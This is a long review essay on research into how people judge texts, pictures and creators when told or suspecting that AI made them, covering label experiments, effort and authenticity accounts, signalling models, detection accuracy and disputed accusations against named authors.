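*Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (Zhang and Gosline, 2023) compared readers who were told the true source of a text with readers who were told nothing about it. The texts were short advertisements for products such as an air fryer, and campaign messages on subjects such as recycling. Ten professional writers at a large consulting firm wrote some of them alone, GPT-4 wrote others alone, and for the rest, one had the final say after seeing what the other had written. Readers who were told nothing gave higher ratings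 to the pieces that GPT-4 wrote or finished. Readers who knew the source rated the purely human pieces higher than the uninformed readers did, but rated the other pieces no differently. This narrowed the gap, though the AI's pieces were still rated at least as highly. Zhang and Gosline conclude that people favour humans but have no aversion to AI.

Readers with the same preferences can appear either averse to AI or biased towards humans, depending on who they assume wrote an unlabelled text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rate a text 6.0 if they are certain a human wrote it, 5.4 if they are certain a machine did, and in between, weighted by the odds, if they are unsure. Readers who are 90 per cent sure of a human author rate the unlabelled text 5.94, so an AI label lowers the rating by 0.54 and a human label raises it by only 0.06, which looks like aversion to AI. Readers who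 are 90 per cent sure of a machine author rate it 5.46, so an AI label lowers the rating by only 0.06 and a human label raises it by 0.54, which looks like favouritism towards humans.

This may explain part of what Zhang and Gosline found. One of their comparison groups knew that the pieces came from four methods, only one of which did not use AI, so those readers had good reason to expect some AI in any given piece. It explains less of the comparison with readers who had heard no mention of AI, because in 2023 fewer people would have suspected AI unprompted. The writers' credentials don't seem to explain the result either. Readers who knew that the pieces came from leading professionals and an advanced AI, but not which was which, gave no higher ratings than readers who knew nothing about the sources.

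The British survey on universal basic income supports the opposite view. It compared an AI label with no label, so a bonus for human authorship can't explain the fall in perceived accuracy. Both reactions probably exist, in proportions that depend on the kind of work and on what people already assume. If readers come to assume that unlabelled text is AI-made, they will learn little from an AI label, and human authors will have more to gain from proving they wrote something themselves.

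### Does a label change what people do?

A person can think less of an article and still be persuaded by it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Participants rated their support for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, from 0 to 100, then read a message in favour of it and rated their support again. GPT-4o wrote every message, but some participants were told that the author was an expert AI model, some that it was a human policy expert, and some were told nothing about the author.

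On average, support rose by 9.74 points. The rise was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label, and 0.11 points larger than with no label. Both differences could easily be due to chance. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or on whether they meant to share it. Nearly 95 per cent of those who saw the AI label believed it, so these results can't be explained by participants missing the label.

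The paper's title is a little stronger than its result. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the AI and human labels runs from a loss of 2.89 points to a gain of 0.80, and a loss of 2.89 would be almost a third of a message's average effect. When Gallegos and colleagues left out people who doubted their label, the estimated loss was larger, at 1.82 points, though still just short of statistical significance. Older participants did respond less to the AI label than to the human one. But a law requiring AI labels would mostly add them to messages that would otherwise have no label. The estimated effect of that change was close to zero, and a loss of more than about 1.7 points was unlikely, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that labels will blunt AI propaganda.

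Wang and colleagues also found no detectable change in support for universal basic income, even though their label made the article seem less accurate. They suggest that interest is an immediate reaction to what a person has just read, while support for a policy depends on longer-held political views. Alternatively, the label may have reduced support by a small amount that the study missed. If a one-point drop in perceived accuracy lowered support by a quarter of a point, the observed drop of 0.163 would lower it by about 0.04 points, too little for even a survey of nearly 4,000 people to detect reliably.

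The label lowered perceived accuracy in Britain but not in America, and the difference in wording may be the reason. The American label described the AI as "expert", while the British one named ChatGPT and did not mention expertise. Altay and Gilardi's headlines, which people were less willing to share, were labeled only "AI-generated".

A label may even mislead people about what is true. In an online experiment in China in spring 2024, 433 people rated the credibility of eight health posts that GPT-4 had written in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were accurate and four repeated false rumours, and some carried a red notice saying that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The notice lowered the credibility of the accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, but raised that of the false ones. One proposed explanation is that people think of machines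 as objective, which lends a rumour some authority. The notice may instead have only made readers less sure of their own judgement. The researchers had picked accurate posts that people already found credible and false ones that people already doubted, so greater uncertainty would move both groups of ratings towards the middle. The result rests on only eight posts and conflicts with Altay and Gilardi's, in which the label reduced belief in true and false headlines alike. It would need to be replicated before it could support a policy.

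The kind of message probably also matters. Gallegos and colleagues used messages full of evidence and expert opinion, and they note that such arguments may persuade people whoever makes them. They expect a larger penalty for messages that sound personal. "I know how you feel" means much less if no one behind the message does, whereas a reader can accept a statistic about drug prices and forget where it came from.

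Emotional support shows the opposite split between ratings and behaviour, with people often rating the AI higher but still going to a human. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* calls this a paradox, and a 2026 paper, *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, describes the same pattern. It notes that most earlier experiments assigned people to a human or an AI, whereas outside the laboratory they choose whom to turn to. Rubin and colleagues offered a choice, and people who wanted emotional engagement consistently chose a human. Some were willing to wait days or weeks for a human's reply when a chatbot would have answered at once, according to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*.

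The paradox is smaller than it looks. People rate a reply after reading it, when they can judge its wording, but they choose between a person and a chatbot beforehand, when they have only an idea of who will answer. Better wording would do little to win over someone who has already decided to wait for a person, because they would never read the chatbot's reply.

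## Why does it matter to people who made a thing?

People who wait days for a person's reply when a chatbot would answer at once want something that depends on who sends it. Psychologists, economists and sociologists have proposed several accounts of what these people want, and most could also apply to a story or a painting. The accounts often predict the same label penalty, so the most useful evidence comes from cases where their predictions differ.

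### How much work went into it

Readers may mark machine work down because they think nobody worked hard on it. *The Effort Heuristic* (Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues, 2004) describes the habit of judging a thing's quality by how much work seems to have gone into it. In one experiment, everyone read the same poem, but some people were told that the poet had spent 4 hours on it and others 18. Those told 18 hours rated the poem more highly and thought a magazine would pay more for it. In another, people compared two paintings by Deborah Kleven and tended to prefer whichever one they were told had taken 26 hours rather than 4. Self-described art experts relied on this clue as much as everyone else.

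In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) looked for the same habit in readers of AI fiction. The chatbot Claude wrote two summery stories of about 200 words, and 254 Americans each read one. Some saw the name of an American short fiction writer above the story, some saw that Claude had written it, and the rest saw no author line. The readers rated the story from 1 to 7 on four questions and guessed how long the author had spent on it.

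| Label | Typical guess, in minutes | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human author | 148 | 4.72 |
| No author line | 75 | 4.37 |
| AI author | 6 | 4.52 |

The guesses are averaged as geometric means, which limit the effect of a few enormous guesses. The label changed people's guesses about the effort by a factor of more than 20, but the differences in ratings could all be due to chance.

That is weak evidence that the label did no harm, because there were so few readers. The averages and spreads that Todasco and Cesare report give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.24 to 0.64 points for the human label's advantage over the AI label. A full-point penalty for the AI label is therefore very unlikely, but the results are consistent with a small penalty, no penalty or a small bonus. The effect on liking that Bellaiche and colleagues found for paintings would be about a quarter of a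 point on this scale, which a sample of this size could easily miss.

People who guessed that a story had taken longer also enjoyed it more (a correlation of 0.29 overall, and 0.37 among those who saw the AI label). But apparent effort probably affected enjoyment less than the correlation implies. Todasco and Cesare only measured the guesses, and a reader who enjoys a story may assume for that reason that somebody took trouble over it. One of their own estimates also suggests a smaller effect. For one story, they calculated that the AI label reduced enjoyment by about 1.0 points by making the work seem quick, and raised it by about 1.1 points in some other way. Perhaps readers were impressed that a machine could write it, but it would be quite a coincidence if that gain almost exactly cancelled the loss.

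The original findings are also less reliable than their fame suggests. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a register of replications, reports that Ziano and colleagues (2023) reproduced the result for paintings, but failed to reproduce the one for the poem and got mixed results on a second attempt. People's beliefs about art also seem to matter. In *Of great art and untalented artists*, Cho and Schwarz (2008) found that people drew different conclusions from effort depending on whether they had in mind the theory that good art takes effort or that it takes talent. The effect can reverse for everyday drawings. In *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, students rated drawings as less creative when they had supposedly taken more effort.

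In a better test, researchers would tell readers how much effort a story took. They might tell some readers of an AI-labelled story that the AI's user spent a month going through two hundred drafts, and others that the story came from a single request. If both groups rated it equally, lack of effort would be a poor explanation for the penalty. Todasco and Cesare call for experiments that manipulate effort in this way.

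### A maker who meant it

People value a copy less than the original, even when the forger worked harder on it than the artist did. In *Art and authenticity*, Newman and Bloom (2012) studied why through five experiments in which people considered imaginary cases of an original object and its duplicate. They varied the kind of object, such as a painting or a piece of furniture, and the circumstances in which each version was made. According to The Psychologist's summary, they concluded that people value an original partly as a unique creative performance and partly because the artist physically touched it.

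Touch can't explain much of the penalty for AI writing. A novel loses nothing when more copies are printed, and few readers expect to own the manuscript. But a story is still a performance, in that somebody chose to tell it and meant something by it. Perceived authenticity is the belief that a work comes from a particular maker who meant it. In a related argument about pottery and jewellery, Kreuzbauer, King and Basu propose in *The Mind in the Object* that people prefer handmade objects to machine-made ones because a handmade object gives material form to someone's expression. Interest in what the maker meant starts early. Bloom and Markson (1998) found that children of three or four name a drawing by what the artist intended, even when it looks more like something else.

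On this account, the problem is that people don't believe a machine has anything to express, which would explain why they find the same consoling reply less empathic when it is labelled as AI. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) asked 261 people in Japan to read texts and rate the supposed author. They then told the readers that AI had written or edited some proportion of each text and asked them to rate the author again. One reader had thought a text was well written but, after learning about the AI, felt "like it lacked a soul". The account also fits the painting experiments, in which the label affected how profound a picture seemed much more than how much people liked it.

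A sketch that a master draws in thirty seconds should lose value if audiences care about effort, but keep it if they care about authenticity. If authenticity is what matters, a machine's output should also gain nothing from a week of running time, and a work should recover some value when a person uses AI to carry out a definite intention. Nakano and colleagues' results give some support to this last prediction. In 183 comments, readers described the AI as a suitable assistant or said that it made no difference, and 125 of those comments concerned texts in which AI had supposedly supplied less than half. However, people who rated medical advice gave a doctor working with AI no more credit than an AI alone.

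The account would be seriously weakened if people marked a picture down equally whether an artist had planned every detail before using the AI or had typed one line and accepted the result. It already explains little about reactions to factual work. Few people read a report on universal basic income to encounter its author's mind, yet an AI label made such a report seem less accurate.

### What a letter reveals about its sender

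An apology tells its recipient something about the person who sent it. Economists call an action a signal when the money, time or effort it takes gives others information about something they can't observe directly. Michael Spence developed this idea in 1973 to explain how employers can learn about workers from their education.

Suppose that 100 people have each offended a friend, and that 50 of them are sorry. A decent letter of apology takes 60 minutes to write. Those who are sorry would give up 120 minutes to be forgiven, and the others would give up only 15. The sorry ones write, the others don't bother, and every friend who gets a letter can rely on it. This works as long as

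value of forgiveness to those who don't care < cost of the letter < value of forgiveness to those who do

which here is 15 < 60 < 120. Now let a chatbot cut the cost to one minute. Everyone gains by sending a letter, so all 100 send one. The chance that a given sender is sorry is 50 per cent, exactly what the friend would have guessed with no letter at all. Since letters now persuade less, sending one is worth less, but even at half its former value it is worth 7.5 minutes to someone who doesn't care, for one minute's work. The letters may well be better written than before.

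In practice, some people will keep writing their own apologies. Suppose 45 of the 50 who are sorry do so and the other 5 use AI. Of the 50 who aren't sorry, 25 use AI and 25 send nothing.

| What the friend receives | Sorry | Not sorry | Chance that the sender is sorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A letter from an unknown source | 50 | 25 | 67% |
| A letter labelled as AI-written | 5 | 25 | 17% |
| A letter known to be the sender's own | 45 | 0 | 100% |
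| No letter | 0 | 25 | 0% |

An AI label cuts the friend's confidence from 67 to 17 per cent, even if the wording is identical. Sincere people who wrote their own letters also lose, because a friend who can't tell how a letter was written has only 67 per cent confidence in it.

The evidence on real apologies is thin. One of the 18 texts in Nakano and colleagues' experiment was a letter of apology, and a reader who learned that AI had supplied a tenth of it wrote, "I can't help but question whether it's truly sincere." The broader results fit the model better than they fit a general dislike of machine prose. The texts included three personal messages: an email to an old friend, a letter of thanks and a letter to a friend in hospital. When readers learned about the AI, their ratings of the writer's likeability fell by about half a point more per question, on a seven-point scale, for these messages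 than for factual texts such as an encyclopedia entry. Trust also fell further. Readers gave their ratings before and after learning about the AI within minutes of each other, so some may have lowered the second set because they thought the researchers expected it.

Job applications offer much stronger evidence. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied programmers on Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off jobs and freelancers apply with a short proposal and a price. They scored proposals from 0 to 18, giving most weight to how closely each one was tailored to the job. In their version of the model, all workers want the job, but more able workers find it easier to write a tailored proposal, so tailoring is a sign of ability.

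Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation better than another improved a worker's chances as much as asking for $25.67 less. After March 2024, the same advantage was worth only $14.85. Employers cared less about the quality of proposals, while the average score on the researchers' measure had risen from 5.16 to 7.50.

The employers had good reason, because in the earlier period each extra point was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance that the worker they hired would finish the job with a five-star rating. In the later period, that link had disappeared. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took more time scored lower on average.

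Galdin and Silbert also used the earlier data to simulate a market in which employers learned nothing from proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. This is an extreme case, because real employers were still paying something for tailoring in 2024. The before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of easier writing from everything else that changed on the site. But Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, found a similar pattern on the rival site Upwork. After ChatGPT's release, clients there gave less weight to the skills and experience in workers' profiles, and more to price, in the kinds of work most exposed to AI.

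AI may not ruin every written signal. In *Labor market signals* (2026), language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but this did not lead to more interviews because the models mostly improved standard passages that matter less to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves, which is consistent with the third row of the table. Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* describes work by the economist Bo Cowgill, who argues that AI can reveal skill more clearly under some conditions. This could happen if the most skilled applicants were also the best at using AI, since the gap between their letters and everyone else's would grow.

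The model would be wrong if recipients still discounted AI-assisted letters that predicted their senders' conduct as well as the old ones did. It also implies that people should care less about AI use when they have no interest in the sender. Todasco and Cesare's readers had never heard of the author named above their story and had nothing to find out about that person, which may be one reason the label made so little difference.

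### Trust in people who admit to using AI

People who use AI for ordinary work can lose others' trust even when they don't need to prove their feelings or ability. In all 13 experiments in *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), participants trusted people and organisations that disclosed their use of AI less than those that didn't. More than 5,000 people took part, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), an article from the researchers' university. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16 per cent when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18 per cent less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20 per cent less. Saying that the AI had only proofread the work, or that a human had checked it, did not prevent the loss. Trust fell even further when somebody else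 exposed the use of AI.

Schilke and Reimann explain the loss of trust in terms of legitimacy, the sense that someone's conduct is proper for the setting. Students expect a professor to read their essays, and a professor who has a program grade them breaks that expectation, even if the grades are fair. In the experiments, a general aversion to algorithms did not fully account for the loss, which appeared whether people disclosed their AI use voluntarily or because they had to.

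In a follow-up paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann tried to show how this happens. They asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. The half who saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT trusted him less than the others did (d = 0.46). They also rated his way of working as less typical, and him as less committed to his job and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann propose that unusual conduct puts people on alert, which then makes them doubt the person's commitment and sincerity.

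The experiment can't confirm that order, as the researchers acknowledge, because they varied only the disclosure and measured everything else. When they analysed the three judgements together, how typical the director's methods seemed had almost no separate connection with trust. They take this as a sign that typicality affects trust through the other two judgements. It could equally mean that novelty hardly matters, and that people distrust the director because he seems to have made no effort and not to have meant what he wrote. In that case, legitimacy is largely a new name for causes already on the list. A dismissal letter is also an extreme example. Workers might resent a director who had his secretary write it, but the experiment didn't include that comparison. If a human ghostwriter reduced trust in him as much as ChatGPT did, the reaction would have little to do with AI.

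If the penalty comes from broken expectations, it should fade as those expectations change. The loss of trust was smaller among people who liked technology, which hints at this, but it did not disappear, and Reimann told his university that even frequent users of AI showed it. A small experiment with 40 news readers, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, also complicates the explanation. Their trust fell when an article carried a detailed account of how AI had helped, but not when it carried a single line saying so, although both made them check sources more often. Broken expectations should lower trust in both cases. Perhaps the details gave readers more to object to, but with 40 people the difference could easily be chance.

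### Objections to how AI is made and used

Some people would object to an AI picture even if it were beautiful, its maker were sincere and its use were routine, because they think the system behind it wronged other people. Most research on this objection concerns artists, who have more at stake than their audiences.

The best-documented complaint from people who make things is that companies trained models on their work without asking. The artists interviewed in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, compared this to tracing, which means copying another artist's drawing without permission or credit and is taboo among people who draw fan art. One of them said that asking for consent would make generative AI "a lot more ethical", but she still worried that people would use the resulting models to make images that demean others.

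Artists also worry about work. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) reports survey figures from about 250 respondents, of whom 61 per cent agreed that AI models threaten art workers and 81 per cent wanted developers to disclose in detail what art they train on. Yet 46 per cent called AI art models a positive development for art. Since 61 and 46 add up to more than 100, some respondents must have seen the models as both good for art and a threat to art workers.

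There is little direct evidence on whether people drop such objections when quality improves, and the evidence that exists is about behaviour. Research by Bird, cited in *Where Does the Human End?* (2026), found that market pressure can lead artists to adopt AI even when they personally oppose it. In *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026), most participants strongly disliked generative AI and chose not to use it, but some had to work from AI images that clients sent them. Artists who give in to a client may object just as strongly as before, so rising use is poor evidence that people have changed their minds.

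Audiences' motives are harder to identify. Todasco and Cesare found that people with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend a story labelled as AI-written than one labelled as human-written, while people with a high opinion showed no such difference. But they measured opinion with a single question about general attitudes, which can't distinguish a moral objection from boredom or fear.

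An experimenter could separate these reasons for rejection by showing viewers the same AI-labelled picture with different histories. Some would hear that the developer had trained the model only on work whose artists had agreed and been paid, and others that it had taken the work without asking. If consent made no difference to people who say they object to the training, that objection probably wasn't their main reason for rejecting the picture. The same design would work for objections to AI's energy use, about which there seems to be even less evidence, if viewers were told that making the picture had used either a lot of electricity or very little.

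### What better output could change

Better output should help most against the effort heuristic. In a third experiment, Kruger and colleagues showed people pictures of medieval arms and armour and told them that a smith had spent either 15 or 110 hours on one piece. The supposed effort affected ratings more when the picture was blurred. People seem to rely on effort most when they can't see the quality, so a developer should find this penalty easier to overcome with a program that visibly works than with a poem. Better output would also help somewhat with legitimacy, because Schilke and Reimann found a smaller loss of trust among people who thought AI was highly accurate. The rest of that loss depends on what people come to regard as normal, and a single piece of work can't change that.

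Authenticity is different because a reader who wants to know that somebody was moved can't learn that from the wording, even if a model learns to write a more moving letter. Improvement can do harm when the writing serves as a signal. In the apology example, 25 people who aren't sorry can pass as sorry only because the chatbot writes well enough. If it wrote badly, their friends would see through them, and the 45 people who wrote their own letters would get the credit they deserve.

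Developers could address moral objections by changing how they obtain their training data, whom they pay and how much energy they use. Better output changes none of this, and it could strengthen the objection about jobs, since clients can replace more artists with a model that draws better.

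## What do people do when they only suspect a machine?

Doubts about a machine's sincerity or effort can count against a work only if its audience thinks a machine was involved. Outside experiments, few stories, pictures or posts carry a label that people have reason to trust, so they guess. Most guess badly, and their guesses correlate with how much they like the work.

### How well people guess

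Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked 4,600 people whether a person or a language model had written self-descriptions like those people post on job, dating and lodging sites. In the three main experiments, people were right 50 to 52 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. Paying them for accuracy didn't help, and neither did telling them after each guess whether they were right.

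People tended to make the same mistakes. They took the word "I" and talk of family as signs of a human, although neither was reliable. They also thought bad grammar pointed to a machine, when the human texts contained more of it. Repetition and nonsense were better clues. When a separate group marked which texts had these faults, a simple rule based on their answers would have identified the source 58.8 per cent of the time. The misleading clues were also easy to exploit. When the researchers selected AI texts with the features people associate with humans, people judged 65.7 per cent of them human, compared with 51.7 per cent of the texts humans had written.

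Models have improved greatly since then, but some readers have learned to recognise their writing. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) tested nine paid readers on magazine and news articles, half of them written by AI. Four of the nine rarely or never used language models for writing. They identified 57 per cent of the AI articles but also mistook about 52 per cent of the human ones for AI, and still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The other five often wrote or edited with models. On the same 60 articles, they identified 93 per cent of the AI ones and mistook about 4 per cent of the human ones for AI. These five read 300 articles in all, and their majority vote was wrong about only one.

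The frequent users knew which words the models of 2024 overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", and they expected human writers to make more grammatical slips. The others treated any fancy word or neutral tone as suspicious. But Russell and colleagues found one very good reader and then looked for others with a similar background, so their results show that the skill exists but not how common it is. Single readers were also much less reliable than the group's vote, which matters because an accusation outside a study often starts with one reader. One of the five missed 25 of 30 articles by a newer model, and another accused 9 of 30 human authors in one batch.

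Many texts are now drafted by a person and polished by AI. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, showed 214 people posts from before 2020, three-quarters of which a model had since reworked. Only 49 per cent of their judgements about the source were correct, but they did suspect altered posts more often (43 per cent) than untouched ones (22 per cent). They scored badly because most of the posts were altered and they usually assumed a human author. If only half the posts had been altered, the same habits would have made about 55 per cent of their judgements correct.

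### Liking a picture and thinking a person made it

People's guesses about whether a machine made something also correlate with their tastes. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed an online test that the blog Astral Codex Ten ran in late 2024. Its 11,123 respondents judged whether a human or an AI had made each of 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-made, and most then named a favourite. The organiser had left out AI pictures with obvious defects, such as malformed hands. The median respondent judged 60 per cent of the pictures correctly.

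Among the 9,152 people who named a favourite and had judged it, 76.6 per cent thought a human had made it. Other respondents judged the same pictures human only 54.6 per cent of the time. Some people call most pictures human, and some pictures look human to nearly everyone, so Chen and colleagues allowed for both:

chance of a "human" verdict = person's general tendency + picture's general appearance + β (if it is that person's favourite)

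After accounting for a person's habits and a picture's appearance, being that person's favourite raised a picture's chance of a "human" verdict by an estimated 22.1 percentage points (β). A predicted 60 per cent chance, for example, would become about 82 per cent. The link was positive for all 50 pictures and nearly the same for AI-made favourites (21.8 points) as for human-made ones (22.4). It was no weaker among people who had seen none of the pictures before, so people were not just recognising famous paintings they loved.

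Respondents also gave their opinion of AI art, from 1 (most negative) to 5 (most positive).

| Percentage of each group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose an AI-made favourite | 47 | 53 | 55 | 60 | 60 |
| Of those, believed a human made it | 80 | 78 | 69 | 64 | 56 |
| Chose an AI-made favourite and believed a human made it | 37 | 41 | 38 | 39 | 34 |

AI had made 52 per cent of the pictures, and even the people most hostile to AI art chose AI pictures almost as often as they would have at random. They were also the most accurate group overall at telling AI pictures from human ones, at 63.9 per cent. Yet when their favourite was AI-made, only 20 per cent of them realised it, partly because they tended to choose AI pictures that fooled other people too. People can easily keep a low opinion of AI art if they credit the AI pictures they love to humans.

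The respondents were readers of one blog who chose to take the test, and the pictures were deliberately difficult. So the 47 per cent figure is a poor guide to how often people who dislike AI art would like the AI pictures they usually see.

The same link appears in poetry. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, found that people were more likely to judge ChatGPT's poems human than poems by human poets. In one of their experiments, 230 people rated each of ten poems before guessing its source. On average, they gave the AI poems 5.30 out of 7 for quality and the human poems, by writers including Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson, 4.18. Chen and colleagues reanalysed these answers and found that each extra point of quality went with an 11.5-percentage-point higher chance of a "human" verdict. The poems readers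 liked more were more likely to be AI-written, but readers answered as though liking a poem was a sign that a human had written it.

Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for a machine's incoherence. The computer scientist Ernest Davis had a much lower opinion of the AI's verse and titled his reply *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). The ratings don't refute him, since people who seldom read poetry may well prefer a banal poem they can follow.

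### Which comes first, the liking or the belief?

Perhaps people enjoy a work more because they think a person made it, as the label experiments suggest. Two results fit this explanation. Telling people that the ten poems were by named poets rather than an AI raised quality ratings by 0.81 points, close to the 0.89-point gap between poems that uninformed readers guessed were human and those they guessed were AI. In the picture test, the link between liking a picture and judging it human was also stronger among the people most negative about AI art (24.8 points) than among the most positive (16.6).

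But 16.6 points is still a lot for people who admire AI art, and the influence may run the other way, with people who are moved by a picture concluding that only a person could have made it. Some respondents reasoned like this in their written comments. Fewer than 2 per cent of comments mentioned beauty, emotion, meaning or something similar, but 80 per cent of those came with a verdict of "human". Something else may instead cause both reactions. For example, a viewer who senses an intention behind a picture may like it and think it human for that reason. Or people may want their answers to agree with each other.

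The data can't separate these explanations because all of them predict the same link, and nobody changed how much people liked a work while keeping the work the same. The order of the questions doesn't settle it either. In the picture test, people named a favourite last, so they may have chosen from the pictures they had already called human. The poetry readers gave their ratings first, but they knew the study was about authorship and could have formed a suspicion before rating the poem.

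Chen and colleagues propose an experiment based on the finding that a mood influences people's judgements less once they notice what caused it. Researchers might play pleasant music while people look at pictures, and remind half of them that music affects how they feel. If people treat their pleasure as evidence that a human made the picture, the reminder should weaken the link between pleasure and that belief. If believing that a human made the picture causes the pleasure, the reminder should make little difference.

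Until somebody runs such an experiment, a reader's complaint that a story "looks like AI" may mean little more than that they dislike it.

### Trust when some of the writers may be machines

People can trust a writer less when they suspect that AI wrote the text, even if they are wrong. In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) asked people to rate how much they trusted Airbnb hosts based on profiles that the hosts had written themselves. The average rating was 66.6 out of 100 both among people who were told that AI had written every profile and among people who were told that the hosts had. But when people were told that AI had written only some of the profiles, they trusted a host less if they suspected that AI had written that host's profile. The researchers named this the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in *Blade Runner*.

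The effect of suspicion on trust looks very large in a simple comparison. In one group, hosts scored 78.3 for trust when people thought the profile was definitely human and 61.7 when they thought it was definitely AI. But people may be quicker to suspect a profile they already distrust, just as they may be quicker to suspect a picture they dislike.

A fairer estimate comes from an experiment with 15 profiles that earlier readers had found machine-like and 15 that had seemed human. People who believed that hosts had written everything rated the machine-like profiles 1.8 points higher than the human-seeming ones. People randomly assigned to hear that some profiles were AI-written rated them 1.3 points lower, a relative loss of 3.1 points. The relative loss was 5.0 points when people also had to say how strongly they suspected each profile. So suspicion itself did lower ratings, but by much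 less than the 16.6-point gap.

*Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) cites reports of the effect in chats, online dating and email. The effect probably occurs only when people have a reason to wonder about the source. Joos and colleagues didn't mention AI until people had finished rating the LinkedIn posts, and trust in the altered and human posts differed by only 0.02 on a five-point scale. Publicity about AI writing could therefore reduce trust in people who never use it.

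### Suspicion in book reviews

Reviews show how readers express suspicion when no researcher has asked about it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. Dibia used a language model to find reviewers who suspected that AI had written the book, and checked every review it flagged. It flagged 38 reviews, or 4.4 per cent. The rate was 35.1 per cent for books about generative AI, all from three titles, and under 6 per cent in each of the other seven categories.

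Some reviewers had good evidence that a book was machine-written. One said that a herbal guide's author didn't exist and that its photographs showed the wrong plants. Others had no evidence, and two of them claimed that AI had written books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Those two were presumably using "AI" to mean bad writing.

The subject of a book also seemed to affect whether readers blamed AI for its faults. Among reviewers who complained strongly that a book was shallow, 13.0 per cent also suspected AI if the book was about AI or machine learning, compared with 4.4 per cent if it was about gardening, history or self-help. Books about AI may prompt readers to suspect AI, but more of them may also contain AI text. Dibia couldn't check whether they do, because nobody knows which of the books contain it.

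Accused books ranked no lower on the bestseller lists than the others. This is only weak evidence that suspicion is harmless, since a book whose sales collapsed because of suspicion would not have been in the sample.

### Accusations against named creators

Suspicion can do much more harm when it falls on a particular person, as it did in the Commonwealth prize dispute. In August 2026, viewers of the science educator Hank Green heard him say "I appreciate the pushback" in a video about human language. Chatbots often use the phrase, and some fans suspected that he was reading an AI-written script. Green denied reading from a script but said that he had used AI in his research. *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning* (Cobb, 2026) describes a swift and strong backlash. Four ordinary words can't show whether he was reading a script, especially since people who talk to chatbots all day may pick up their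 phrases.

In September, a little-known account on X said that the detector Pangram had classed *C'était ça ou mourir*, a prize-winning novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien, as almost entirely AI-written. Orélien denied using AI, and his publishers at first defended him, as Stargardter and Cheng (2026) reported in *Canadian and French publishers stand by author accused of using AI*. In October, the novel dropped out of contention for the Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary prize, over the AI allegations and separate claims of plagiarism. Orélien then stopped gathering evidence that he had written it himself, according to *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (2026), a report by Entangled Text, which sells AI writing software.

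His Canadian publisher, Boréal, cut ties with him after an outside analysis found AI-related markers in the metadata of some files. But Boréal said it couldn't establish how he had used AI and that there might never be a definitive answer (Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author*, 2026). The markers are evidence of some AI use, which counts against his denial, but they don't show that a machine wrote the novel, since a program that only corrected spelling might leave similar traces.

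The case against Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, a first-time novelist, rests on less evidence. In November, her agent withdrew *Wild Horse Country* from sale to publishers after one of them ran it through the detector Pangram, and began to undo deals already made abroad (Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag*, 2026). O'Connor Mertens denies using AI to write the book and says she has drafts, handwritten notes and research to prove it (The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*). Her agent had seen eleven drafts and a notebook of plans but still wrote of a "significant question-mark" over the novel, in a letter that Kathleen Schmidt reposted on Substack. The Commonwealth Foundation cleared its winners on similar evidence. Schmidt also mentions two other detectors that did not flag the book, and nobody has publicly established that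 AI wrote any of it.

Pangram is among the better detectors. In Russell and colleagues' test, it caught 98 per cent of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3 of the 150 human ones, or 2 per cent. Even that rate would harm many people if publishers relied on the score alone. If a publisher scanned 1,000 manuscripts, of which AI wrote 50, the detector would flag 49 of those and 19 of the 950 by humans, so humans would have written 28 per cent of the flagged manuscripts. The test used short articles, so the error rate for novels could be higher or lower.

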